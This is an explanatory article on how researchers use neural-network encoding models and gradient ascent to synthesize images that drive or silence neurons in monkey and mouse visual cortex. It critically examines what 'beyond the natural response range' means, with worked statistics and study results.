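# Images optimized by neural networks to drive or silence neurons in the visual cortex

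## Visual neurons, firing rates and the networks that predict them

A computer optimizes an image for a neuron in the visual cortex by adjusting the pixels until an artificial neural network predicts that the neuron will fire as much or as little as possible when an animal sees the image. Researchers then show the image to a monkey and record the neuron's response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used this method to raise activity at recording sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, above the levels that natural images produce. Later experiments targeted deeper areas and tested small changes to ordinary photographs.

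### Spikes, firing rates and baselines

A neuron signals with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, so researchers count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length, expressed in spikes per second (Hz).

The window for counting spikes starts some time after the image appears, because a signal from the eye needs time to reach the cortex. In the primary visual cortex (V1), firing rises steeply after about 50 milliseconds. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, counted spikes from 50 to 100 milliseconds. For the inferior temporal cortex (IT), several stages further on, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural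 vision perturbations*, used 70 to 170 milliseconds. Because these windows are short, a single spike can noticeably change the estimated rate. A neuron firing at 80 spikes per second produces eight spikes in 100 milliseconds, and one more or fewer changes the estimate by 10 spikes per second.

Many neurons also fire when no image is shown. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, measured this baseline during the 300 milliseconds of plain gray screen before each run of images. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the baseline limits how far an image can reduce a cell's firing. Among the 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons they recorded, cells with a high baseline tended to fire both above and below it as the images changed. Cells that fired strongly for only a few images stayed close to a low baseline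 for the rest, so their rates had little room to drop.

### From V1 to IT

Each visual neuron responds to only part of the scene, called its receptive field. Researchers measure its size in degrees of visual angle; the nail of a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo mapped the receptive fields of V4 sites by flashing one-degree white squares across the central ten degrees of the monkeys' view and noting which positions produced spikes. They described this method in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), a conference paper that preceded the 2019 article.

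The ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition, runs from V1 through V4 to IT. Many V1 neurons respond to an edge at a particular orientation. Physiologists call such a neuron a simple cell if its response depends strongly on the edge's exact position, and a complex cell if position matters less. V4 neurons respond to curved contours, textures and combinations of colors. IT neurons respond to complex shapes, including faces and whole objects.

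Receptive fields get larger from V1 to V4 to IT. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information in the Primate Medial Temporal Lobe* gives sizes of 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 near the center of gaze, 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 degrees in IT. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives different estimates of 0.1 to 1 degree for V1, 4.8 degrees for V4 and 5.8 to 12 degrees for IT. By either set of estimates, a picture eight degrees wide, the size Gaziv and colleagues used, spans many V1 receptive fields but could fit inside a single one in IT.

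### What an electrode records

Much of this work relies on the Utah array, a small grid of 96 or so electrodes that surgeons implant in the cortex and leave there. In the arrays that Gaziv and colleagues used, the electrodes were 1.5 millimeters long and 0.4 millimeters apart. Each electrode picks up signals from several nearby neurons, and software logs a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, which Gaziv and colleagues set at three standard deviations. These pooled spikes are called multi-unit activity.

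Isolating a single neuron takes more work. Karantzas and colleagues newly inserted a thin probe with 32 contacts into the cortex for their recordings. Neighboring contacts register the same spike with slightly different shapes, and a program can use those shapes to assign spikes to separate cells, a step known as spike sorting. The researchers then checked each candidate cell by hand. Sorting does not always succeed, and the public V1 recordings that Kindel and colleagues analyzed contain small multi-unit clusters alongside well-isolated cells. "Neural site" is therefore a safer term than "neuron" for what one electrode records.

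Firing rates at three example IT sites from Gaziv and colleagues ranged from 54 to 294, from 78 to 223 and from 27 to 164 spikes per second across 50 ordinary photographs. Each rate is a sum over several cells. If an optimized image raises that sum, one neuron may be firing far faster than usual or several may each be firing somewhat faster, and which of these happened can't be determined from the recording.

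A permanent array lets experimenters return to the same site the next day with images computed overnight, but they need to check that it is the same site. In the 2018 paper, Bashivan and colleagues showed a fixed set of 25 images every day and required each site's pattern of responses to them to correlate at 0.8 or better between days.

### A recording session

The monkey starts a trial by looking at a small dot for 300 milliseconds. In the V4 experiments of 2018, five to seven images then appeared one after another, each for 100 milliseconds with 100 milliseconds of gray in between, and the monkey got water at the end. The trial stopped if its gaze strayed more than one degree from the dot. Gaziv and colleagues showed eight images per trial and let the gaze drift further, while Karantzas and colleagues showed 15 images of 120 milliseconds each without gaps. Some older data, including the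 V1 recordings in Kindel and colleagues' study, come from anesthetized animals.

A neuron's spikes vary each time the same picture is shown, so researchers repeat the picture and average the responses. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so 40 repeats, a common choice, cut it by a factor of about six. Because repeats take time, Gaziv and colleagues showed the 10,000 to 11,000 photographs used to fit their model only twice each, and kept the 40 repeats for the few images whose responses they wanted to compare precisely. At 200 milliseconds per showing, the fitting set alone takes more than an hour, not counting pauses and water rewards.

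The order of the images also matters. A neuron can respond less to something that was just shown, so experimenters shuffle the images. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the IT sessions lasted about five hours, and a photograph and its altered version appeared an average of 25 minutes apart.

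### Encoding models

A monkey can view perhaps 20,000 images in a day, a tiny fraction of all possible images. Researchers can test other images on an encoding model, which predicts a neuron's firing rate for any image.

Most such models start from a convolutional network, a program that passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter gives a large number wherever its pattern occurs. Engineers train the network on labeled photographs, gradually adjusting the filters so that it gets the labels right. In the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) describe filters for oriented edges in the first layers and for more complex patterns in deeper ones, roughly the order found along the ventral stream. This order emerges from training, although the designers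 choose the layered layout.

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, distinguish two ways to get from there to neurons. One is to train a whole network on neural recordings from scratch, which Kindel and colleagues managed for V1 with only 270 images. The other, now the usual one, is to take a network that already classifies photographs, keep it largely fixed, and fit a small readout from one of its layers to the recorded rates. In its simplest form the readout is

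r = w·φ(x) + b

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel values, and φ(x) is the list of numbers, or features, that the chosen layer produces for that image. The list w holds one weight per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the prediction up or down, and r is the predicted firing rate. Only w and b depend on the neuron. Fitting means choosing them to bring r as close as possible to the recorded rates, usually by minimizing the average squared error.

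There are far more weights to fit than data to fit them with. In the 2018 experiment, the features came from the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. That layer produces about 65,000 numbers per image, and the researchers had only 640 images, half of which they set aside for testing. Countless choices of w would match the other 320 responses perfectly but fail to predict responses to new images. Modelers address this by restricting w. The 2018 team first compressed the features into a smaller number of combined ones, then tried a readout that splits the weights into one part for location in the image and another for the feature. Gaziv and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which favors solutions that use few features.

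Early layers tend to predict V1 best, middle layers V4 and late layers IT, so Karantzas and colleagues predict V1 responses from the first layer of one network and V4 responses from a deeper layer of another. They also depart from the simple formula by passing the readout's output through a nonlinear function. Gaziv and colleagues depart from it by letting the pretrained network change slightly during fitting, at a tenth of the normal learning rate, but this had no real effect on the results.

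Researchers test whether a model generalizes by using held-out images, which were not used to fit it. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded firing rates. Karantzas and colleagues kept only neurons with a score above 0.4, which left 98% of their V1 cells and 52% of their V4 cells. Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1, so some researchers divide the score by the highest one the noise allows. With this correction, Kindel and colleagues reported an average of 0.56 over 355 V1 neurons, and 0.69 over those that fired more than five spikes per second.

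This test has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores scale, so a model can rank images correctly and still be far off on how many spikes each will produce. The held-out images are also usually the same sort of photograph or rendered scene as the fitting images, a limitation that Bashivan and colleagues raised in 2018. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict responses to images unlike these, which optimization tends to produce.

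### Gradient ascent on pixels

Write f(x) for the rate that the model predicts for image x. To find an image that makes f large, start from random noise and repeat one small step:

x ← x + η∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry per pixel value, giving how fast the predicted rate would rise if that value increased slightly. The step size η is a small positive number. Each round brightens pixels where brightening would raise the prediction and darkens those where it would lower the prediction, with the largest changes where the effect is strongest. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the procedure look for an image that makes the neuron fire least.

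This works only if the model is differentiable, so that a small change in any pixel produces a small, computable change in the output. Convolutional networks are differentiable almost everywhere. Backpropagation computes all the entries of ∇f(x) in a single pass backward through the layers. For the simple readout above, the gradient doesn't depend on b. Its entry for each pixel is the sum of the features' sensitivities to that pixel, weighted by w.

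A living neuron gives no gradient, only a noisy spike count for each picture. A standard network input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors contains 150,528 values. Nudging each of them once in front of a monkey, at 200 milliseconds per showing, would take over eight hours for one step, and the noise in a single showing would drown the effect of changing one pixel. (Some experimenters do search with the neuron's own responses and no fitted model, but they vary a much shorter list of numbers.)

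The 2018 V4 study ran 700 steps per image and started from five different noise patterns for each site. Gradient ascent can get stuck on a local peak, an image that no small change improves although better images exist elsewhere. Restarting from different noise patterns is a partial check for this, and the five results for a site generally looked alike. Most researchers also add constraints. Karantzas and colleagues held overall contrast fixed so that the search could not succeed simply by increasing it, and for V4 they forced the images to keep the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs.

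### Adversarial perturbations and robust networks

The search can also start from an existing image instead of noise. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to such an image, computed to alter a system's output as much as possible. The idea comes from machine learning, where changes that people hardly notice can make an ordinary image classifier give the wrong label.

Researchers in this field usually measure how small a perturbation is by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. They write the limit on this norm as ε (epsilon), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues point out that turning a single pixel from black to white changes three color values by 1 each, which gives a norm of √3, or about 1.73. But in a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of norm 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by about 0.0026,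 less than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary screen.

Projected gradient descent finds strong perturbations within such a limit. Each round takes a gradient step on δ and then, if δ is longer than ε, scales it back to length ε. The method is called "descent" because programmers usually state the goal as an error to reduce. Guo and colleagues used 100 rounds with steps of length ε/3. They set the target response at an unreachable 1,000 or −1,000 so that the steps would keep pushing the response up or down, and kept the result with the larger predicted change.

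Adversarial training uses this search to train a classifier. For each photograph, the computer looks for a perturbation no larger than a chosen ε that makes the network do badly, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered photograph correctly. The resulting network is robust, meaning that small changes to an image affect its output less.

Robust networks have become common starting points for encoding models. Gradient ascent follows every sensitivity a model has, including any that the neuron lacks, so a model with fewer of these extra sensitivities should produce images that work better on the real neuron. Guo and colleagues compared candidate networks as models of IT and found that the best was ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, adversarially trained with ε = 2. Gaziv and colleagues used the same variant for IT, and Karantzas and colleagues used an adversarially trained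 ResNet-50 for V4.

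## What "beyond the natural response range" means

A site's natural response range is the span of its firing rates over a stated set of natural or naturalistic images. An optimized image exceeds that range if it produces a higher rate than every image in the set, so the result depends on what the set contains. In their 2018 V4 experiment, Bashivan and colleagues counted a site as a success if at least one of its five optimized images produced a higher rate than all 640 reference images. They described this as driving sites "beyond naturally occurring levels". That description is broader than the test supports, because 640 images are a tiny sample of what a monkey sees.

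### Four versions of the claim

In the narrowest sense, the phrase means that the optimized image evoked a stronger response than any reference image the monkey saw during the experiment. Any study that records responses to both kinds of image can test this by comparing the measured rates.

A more demanding version compares the optimized image with the best that a model can find in a large collection. Experimenters run the collection through an encoding model (5,000 photographs in one V4 experiment), show the monkey only the few with the highest predictions, and still measure the neuron's firing rate for both these and the optimized image. But if the model ranks the photograph that would drive the neuron hardest too low, the monkey never sees it. Karantzas and colleagues screened 1.2 million images but relied on predicted responses. As a safeguard, they scored the images again with a second,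 separately fitted model. This protects against errors specific to one fit, but both models were fitted to the same recordings and could share errors.

No experiment can show that an image produces a more extreme response than every natural image would, because nobody can present them all and there is no agreement on which images count as natural. A single photograph that produced a more extreme response would refute the claim. Models can test more images than recordings can, but they are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, fitted models to V4 responses to rendered objects. On held-out images of the same kind, the correlation between predicted and recorded rates was above 0.6 for 85% of sites. On abstract synthetic patterns, this fell to 38% of sites. Models fitted to responses to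 the synthetic patterns could barely predict responses to the rendered objects.

The last version, that an image drives a cell above what it can physiologically produce, is literally contradictory, because the cell did produce the rate. A sensible version would be that the image drives the cell to its maximum firing rate, which depends on how quickly the cell recovers after each spike and how much input it can receive. Showing images alone cannot reveal that maximum, so an experimenter would have to drive the cell some other way, such as by injecting current. A high rate also doesn't prove that the image is the best possible one. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the responses of IT neurons themselves to search for effective images, and repeated searches for the same neuron ended in images that shared some features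 and differed in others. They considered it unclear whether they had found a global optimum, or whether a neuron should have only one.

### How the best response grows with the set

Suppose a neuron's responses to natural images follow a normal distribution and the reference images are n independent draws from it. The expected best response, in standard deviations above the mean, is then approximately

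√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n)

where γ is about 0.577. The formula appears in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, and runs slightly high for small sets: at n = 50 it gives 2.3, while the exact value is closer to 2.2. The expected best grows slowly because very large values are so rare in a normal distribution. Going from 50 images to 1.2 million, a 24,000-fold increase, only moves it from 2.2 to 4.9.

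Many neurons respond weakly to most images and strongly to a few, so their responses have a skewed distribution with a longer upper tail. The exponential distribution is a convenient example, and *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) gives a rule that covers it. Let F(x) be the probability that a random image produces a response of x or less, and let M be the largest of n independent responses. For large n, −ln n − ln(1 − F(M)) follows the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is 0.577. For an exponential with a standard deviation of 1, −ln(1 − F(M)) equals M, so the expected largest response is ln n + 0.577. The mean of this exponential is also 1, which puts the expected largest response ln n − 0.423 above the mean.

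For a cell with a mean response of 50 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 20, the lowest possible response in the exponential case is 30 spikes per second.

| Reference images | Normal: SDs above the mean | Normal: expected best rate | Exponential: SDs above the mean | Exponential: expected best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 95 | 3.5 | 120 |
| 640 | 3.1 | 110 | 6.0 | 170 |
| 2,550 | 3.5 | 120 | 7.4 | 200 |
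| 1.2 million | 4.9 | 150 | 13.6 | 320 |

(Rates are in spikes per second, rounded to the nearest 5.)

Suppose an optimized image drives this cell to 130 spikes per second. If the cell's responses to natural images are normally distributed, that rate is probably higher than the highest response in a set of 2,550 images, but not in a set of 1.2 million. If they are exponentially distributed, it is probably higher than the highest response in the set of 50, but not in any of the others. The same rate can therefore count as beyond the natural range in one experiment and well inside it in another.

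Real neurons fall on both sides of the exponential case. Karantzas and colleagues measured skewness, which is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. In their models' predictions, skewness was below 2 for 315 of 443 V1 neurons and 168 of 205 V4 neurons. However, skewness describes the whole distribution, while the expected best depends on the far end of the upper tail.

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, studied that tail directly. They recorded 674 IT neurons while monkeys viewed 806 photographs of isolated objects, took the strongest 10% of each neuron's responses, and fitted a curve whose shape parameter k describes how fast the tail falls off. A positive k means a power law, in which very large responses are rare but have no upper limit. A k of zero means an exponential tail, and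 a negative k means the tail stops at a finite firing rate. Single neurons had very light tails. Lehky and colleagues concluded that the feature driving each cell is simple enough to appear in a limited set of pictures. If so, the exponential column overstates how much a larger image set would add for IT. But each fit used only about 80 responses, a small sample for predicting the strongest response among a million images, and all the pictures showed single objects on gray.

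Artificial networks allow a more exhaustive check, because a computer can calculate a unit's response to every image in a huge collection, without noise. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, did this for 1,431,167 photographs. In samples of 100 to 10,000 photographs, the sizes typical of neuroscience experiments, the highest activation was well below the highest in the full collection. Optimized images usually produced higher activations than any photograph in the collection. For one unit, the best photograph gave an activation of 40.55 and the optimized image 72.42. These results come from artificial units, but they make it plausible that such images exist for neurons too. They also suggest that outperforming a few hundred photographs is a fairly weak test.

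### Which images are in the set

The calculation assumes independent draws from all natural images, but real reference sets are very different. Each of the 640 images in the 2018 V4 study showed a computer-rendered object from a random view, pasted onto an unrelated photograph. According to Ren and Bashivan, the object's position and size were also random. A V4 receptive field covers only a few degrees, so it might contain a piece of the object, a piece of the background or the artificial border between them. These pictures are best described as "naturalistic". Ordinary photographs might include textures or color combinations that drive a site more strongly, and the set of 640 cannot rule this out.

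Near-duplicates also weaken a set, because a hundred views of similar objects tend to produce similar responses and are less likely to include an extreme one than a hundred unrelated scenes. Hand-picking images can strengthen a set. Ponce and colleagues included faces, bodies and places, which many IT neurons respond to strongly. At one site, the strongest responses were to photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, who visited the monkeys every day. These photographs drew an average of four more spikes per second than the synthetic images, which might have drawn the strongest responses if the photographs had been left out.

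An optimized image also has advantages over a photograph that have little to do with its pattern. The optimizer can put the right feature at the center of the receptive field, at the right size and with strong contrast, while a photograph may contain the same feature off to one side, small and faint. Researchers control for this by cropping photographs to the size and position of the optimized image and equalizing contrast. Karantzas and colleagues gave all images the same l2 norm within each neuron's receptive field. If pixel values are measured from mean gray, dividing this norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square contrast, so equally large patches with the same norm also have the same contrast.

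Images with equal contrast in this sense don't necessarily drive a neuron equally. A fine checkerboard and a broad edge can have the same norm, yet a V1 neuron tuned to broad edges may barely respond to the checkerboard. Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge that some effects of contrast could remain, particularly for images that suppress firing. A cropped photograph with adjusted contrast is a good control for whether the pattern matters, but it is no longer quite a natural image, and the original scene at its own contrast might have produced a higher firing rate.

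### Picking a maximum from noisy averages

Every measured average contains some random error, and choosing the highest average favors images whose error was positive. The chosen image will tend to evoke a weaker response when the monkey sees it again. Suppose 640 images all have the same true response of 80 spikes per second, measured over a 100-millisecond window. If the spike count follows a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean, the standard error for a single showing is about 28 spikes per second. The best of the 640 images would appear to be about 90 spikes per second above its true response. With 40 repeats per image, the standard error falls to about 4.5 and the excess to about 14. The bias is smaller in practice because true responses differ, and only images with true responses near the top are likely to rank first.

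This inflates the reference maximum and makes it harder to beat, but testing several optimized images raises the chance that at least one will beat it. If five optimized images each have a true response equal to the measured reference maximum, each has an even chance of scoring above it. At least one will do so 97% of the time if their errors are independent. The 2018 study required only one of five images to succeed, so it had this advantage, although the inflated reference maximum offsets it to an unknown degree.

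A clean remedy is to choose the best image of each kind using half of the repeats and compare the chosen images on the other half. Ponce and colleagues instead showed equal numbers of synthetic and reference images, each once per round, and compared the highest single-trial responses. To judge the difference, they pooled all the responses, repeatedly drew two random samples from the pool and measured how much the samples' maxima differed by chance. Noise inflates both maxima, so the procedure doesn't obviously favor either kind of image. But because noise helps determine which trials have the highest responses, the difference between those responses is not the same as a difference between average rates.

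### Adaptation, drift and pooled cells

Firing rates also change during a session for reasons unrelated to the current image. In one of Ponce and colleagues' experiments, a neuron's response to the reference images fell by about 15 spikes per second, probably through adaptation. If the reference images had all come first, this decline would have made the synthetic ones seem less effective, so shuffling the two kinds matters here too. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes running two image searches side by side on one neuron, with the images from both shuffled to control for recording quality and the animal's state.

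Comparisons across days are riskier. In the 2018 V4 study, the monkeys saw the reference images on one day and the optimized images on a later one. Bashivan and colleagues therefore rescaled each day's firing rates by subtracting the site's mean response to 25 images they showed daily and dividing by the standard deviation. This corrects for drift that shifts or scales all responses equally. It cannot fully correct for the electrode picking up different cells, although the researchers excluded sites whose response pattern changed too much. Gaziv and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison by recording responses to the original photographs and their altered versions on the same day.

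Pooling can also push a site's response beyond its natural range when no single neuron exceeds its own. Imagine three neurons on one electrode, each firing at 100 spikes per second for its own preferred photograph and at 10 for everything else. The best photograph for the site gives 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 spikes per second. An optimized image that mixes the three preferred features and drives each neuron at 60 gives 180, which is 50% above the site's natural maximum even though each neuron is firing well below its own.

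### Ranges in units of σ

To compare sites with different firing rates, Gaziv and colleagues express changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's average responses to about 50 photographs. They describe 4σ as covering 95% of the site's operating range, or roughly the distance from minimum to maximum. If responses are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 2σ of the mean, a span of 4σ, but the distance from minimum to maximum grows with the number of images, averaging 4.5σ for 50 images, 6.2σ for 640 and 9.8σ for 1.2 million. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers equate the operating range with two standard deviations, so a percentage of "the range" is hard to interpret without the σ value.

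The σ used by Gaziv and colleagues also involves whitening, which rescales the responses of all the recorded sites together so that they no longer correlate. If two sites have a correlation of 0.6, raising one by one standard deviation without changing the other counts as a shift of 1.25σ. The team found that scaling each site separately instead made little difference to their conclusions.

A large increase in σ units can still leave a site's response below its response to the best photograph. If a photograph produces a response 2σ below the mean, an increase of 4σ brings it to 2σ above, which is still short of the best response expected from 50 photographs. At one of Gaziv and colleagues' example sites, altered photographs raised activity by an average of 3.5σ, a change the researchers describe as exceeding the natural operating range. The average rate reached was 152 spikes per second,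 below the 164 produced by the best unaltered photograph.

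## Images synthesized from fitted models and tested in area V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded the responses of sites in monkey V4 to a set of reference images, fitted an encoding model to those responses, used gradient ascent on the model to synthesize images for chosen sites, and showed the new images to the same monkeys on a later day. Most earlier studies had only fitted a model and checked it on more images of the same kind. Synthesis is a harder test because the new images differ more from those used for fitting.

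The researchers also wanted to answer critics who doubted that a complex network provides an understanding of neurons, even if it predicts their responses well. In their 2018 conference paper, Bashivan and colleagues asked instead what the models enable people to do. DiCarlo was blunter in MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019), a report on the final article: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

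The conference paper covers two monkeys and gives the number of sites that reached each goal. The final article in *Science* uses more data. Ren and Bashivan, who later reanalyzed its recordings, count 232 sites in three monkeys.

### Raising one site at a time

The two monkeys in the 2018 paper, M and N, each had one 96-electrode Utah array in the part of V4 that handles the center of gaze. The arrays gave 50 usable sites in M and 25 in N. The researchers dropped the sites whose responses had changed by the day of the final test, which left 45 in M and 17 in N.

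The simpler of the two goals was "stretch". An image had to drive one site above its highest response to any of the 640 reference images, and the other sites could do anything. The harder goal, "one-hot", was to drive one site up while holding all the others at baseline. Bashivan and colleagues reported these results:

| Outcome | Monkey M (45 sites) | Monkey N (17 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch: search found no usable image | 2 (4%) | 1 (6%) |
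| Stretch: target reached 95% of its reference maximum | 40 (89%) | 14 (82%) |
| Stretch: target exceeded its reference maximum | 29 (64%) | 12 (70%) |
| One-hot: search found no usable image | 16 (35%) | 5 (29%) |
| One-hot: target reached 95% of its reference maximum | 24 (53%) | 9 (53%) |
| One-hot: target exceeded its reference maximum | 14 (31%) | 5 (29%) |

A search counted as failed if it found no image with a higher predicted response than the noise it started from. The monkeys never saw images from failed searches, but the percentages include the sites where the search failed. Without those sites, the stretch goal was met at 29 of 43 sites in monkey M and 12 of 16 in monkey N.

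At another eleven sites in M and two in N, the best stretch image came within 5% of the reference maximum without passing it. The paper's table defines the 95% threshold as 95% of that maximum, but the main text describes it as the 95th percentile of the reference responses. The percentile would be a much easier target, because about 32 of the 640 reference images would exceed it.

Images that started from the same noise but targeted different sites looked clearly different, even when the sites had overlapping receptive fields. The models for all the sites used the same AlexNet features and differed only in their fitted readouts, so the differences between the images must come from the recordings.

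For the final article, MIT News reports that the synthetic images raised activity by about 40% on average compared with natural images like those used to build the model. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with each site's best natural image or a typical one. This matters because a site exceeds its natural response range only if it responds more strongly to the synthetic image than to its best natural image. V4 neurons often respond more than twice as strongly to a well-chosen photograph as to a random one, so a 40% gain over a typical image would be well within that range.

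### Raising one site and holding the rest

For the one-hot goal, baseline meant a site's predicted response to the random-noise images from which the searches started. This is not the same as silence, because noise can make a V4 site fire. The 2018 paper describes the goal in words, but a score like this one would have the same effect:

J(x) = fₜ(x) − λ Σ (fᵢ(x) − bᵢ)²

Here fₜ(x) is the predicted rate of the target site for image x, fᵢ(x) is the predicted rate of another site i, and bᵢ is that site's baseline. The sum runs over all other recorded sites, and λ weights their departures from baseline.

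The formula shows why the search failed six or seven times as often as it did for stretch. With a linear readout, two sites with similar weights also have similar gradients, so a change to the image that raises the target's predicted rate also raises the other site's, and the penalty cancels much of the gain. If two sites had identical weights, no image could separate their predicted rates. Sites with similar weights become more common as an array records from more sites in one small patch of cortex.

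Success may also have dropped from about two thirds of sites to about 30% because each site had five chances at the stretch goal but, according to the methods, only one at the one-hot goal.

Success in the table also depends only on the target site's firing rate. For the other sites, Bashivan and colleagues report that one-hot images generally produced less activity than stretch images, and they plot two examples. They describe the control as partial. In the final article, they more confidently claim "unprecedented independent control" of whole populations, but concede that the method is "not yet perfect". According to MIT News, the team worked with groups of 5 to 40 neurons and could raise the activity of most targets with little increase in the neurons around them. Later researchers developed population control further in IT.

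### Accuracy on synthetic images

The final article also reports how well the model predicted responses to the synthetic images. MIT News gives an accuracy of about 54%, compared with nearly 90% for natural images. The researchers did not refit the model with the responses to the synthetic images, though they planned to.

An optimized image can outperform the best reference image even when the model's prediction is poor. Suppose a model predicts 150 spikes per second for the optimized image and 100 for the best reference image, but the site actually fires at 115 and 100. The model has overestimated the optimized image's advantage by a factor of more than three. Such overestimates are expected because gradient ascent maximizes the prediction, which can be high either because the site responds strongly or because the model overestimates its response.

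The figure of nearly 90% may partly reflect how the study corrected for noise. In the preprint *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) asked why a linear readout from ResNet-50 scored only 0.45 on their V4 recordings when Bashivan's group had reported 0.89 for a model of the same general kind. Both scores are fractions of the explainable variance, the part of a neuron's variation across images that is not due to noise. Bashivan's group estimated the noise by splitting the repeats of each image into two halves and correlating them. When Cowley and colleagues applied this correction to their own data, a few neurons scored above 1, which should be impossible. On the public recordings from Bashivan's study, a standard ResNet-50 model scored 0.73 with the split-half correction and 0.59 with a newer correction designed to be unbiased.

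The older correction therefore adds about 0.15. The preprint attributes most of the remaining difference to the choice of sites. Bashivan's group kept only sites that stayed stable for days, while Cowley's group kept many more, including noisier ones. The "nearly 90%" figure thus describes selected sites under a generous measure, but the gap between natural and synthetic images remains, provided both of Bashivan's figures use the same correction.

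Ren and Bashivan checked whether the gap was specific to one network. They fitted readouts from 38 networks to V4 responses to naturalistic images, then tested them on held-out naturalistic images and on synthetic ones. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on the naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on the synthetic ones. Because all 38 networks did worse on the synthetic images, errors specific to the network that generated those images cannot explain the gap.

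Progress in computer vision did little to close this gap. Networks that were better at labeling photographs, or more accurate on sketches, paintings or corrupted photographs, were not significantly better at predicting responses to synthetic images. Training on far larger image collections didn't help either. Deeper and wider networks did somewhat better, as did networks trained without labels using Momentum Contrast. Most robust versions of ResNet-50 also predicted responses better than the standard version, and those trained with intermediate perturbation sizes did best.

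The gap was smaller in the third monkey. Ren and Bashivan suggest this was because its recorded sites had receptive fields farther from the center of gaze, and because the patterns in many of its synthetic images took up less of the picture. Larger patterns may set off interactions across the visual field that these networks don't capture.

They also compared models that predicted a given site about equally well, within 2% of each other. Many of these models disagreed widely about individual images, so the "best" image a researcher synthesizes may depend on which model they pick.

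### The inception loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, developed the same cycle in mice and named it the "inception loop", a term many researchers now use. They imaged more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice with a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal of neural activity. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times. The team trained a network overnight and computed an MEI for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days, they found the same cells by their positions in a three-dimensional image of the tissue and showed the mice the MEIs.

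The usual model of a V1 neuron's preferred image is a Gabor patch, a blurred spot of parallel stripes. Many of the mouse MEIs instead contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the MEI than to the best Gabor patch found using the model. The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for the best natural image, cropped to the MEI's size and position and matched to its contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly to the MEI than to this crop. The MEI's advantage was statistically significant in 52 neurons, while 11 others responded significantly more strongly to the crop.

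The natural crops often closely resembled the MEIs. The features that drove these cells were therefore common in ordinary scenes, and optimization mainly produced cleaner versions of them.

### Single neurons in V4

Results from a Utah array can reflect the combined preferences of several cells. Willeke et al., in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* (2026), ruled this out by isolating single neurons with a thin 32-contact probe. They recorded more than 1,200 neurons in two monkeys over 100 sessions. The paper appeared in *eLife* as a reviewed preprint, which the journal publishes with the reviewers' comments.

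A newly inserted probe can record the same neurons for only one session, so the team had to fit the models and test the synthesized images within a day. In the first part of a closed-loop session, the monkey saw about 7,500 grayscale photographs once each and another 75 repeatedly. The recording continued while software separated the signals of individual neurons and the researchers fitted readouts to a robust ResNet-50. Fitting took about two minutes per model. They then picked the six neurons whose responses the model predicted best, synthesized MEIs for them, and showed those images to the monkey.

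The researchers limited each MEI's contrast and blurred the image slightly after each optimization step to suppress fine pixel noise. For comparison, they cropped 5,000 unused photographs to the MEI's outline, matched their contrast to the MEI's, and kept the seven crops with the highest predicted response for each neuron.

The neurons were hard to track. The researchers required that at least 95% of a cell's spikes match the same cell before and after the break, and 82 neurons met this requirement. They excluded 27 of these because their responses to the repeated photographs had changed too much. That left 55 neurons from 24 sessions, all in one monkey. If each session had six neurons, there were 144 candidates, so the results describe a little over a third of a group already chosen for being predictable.

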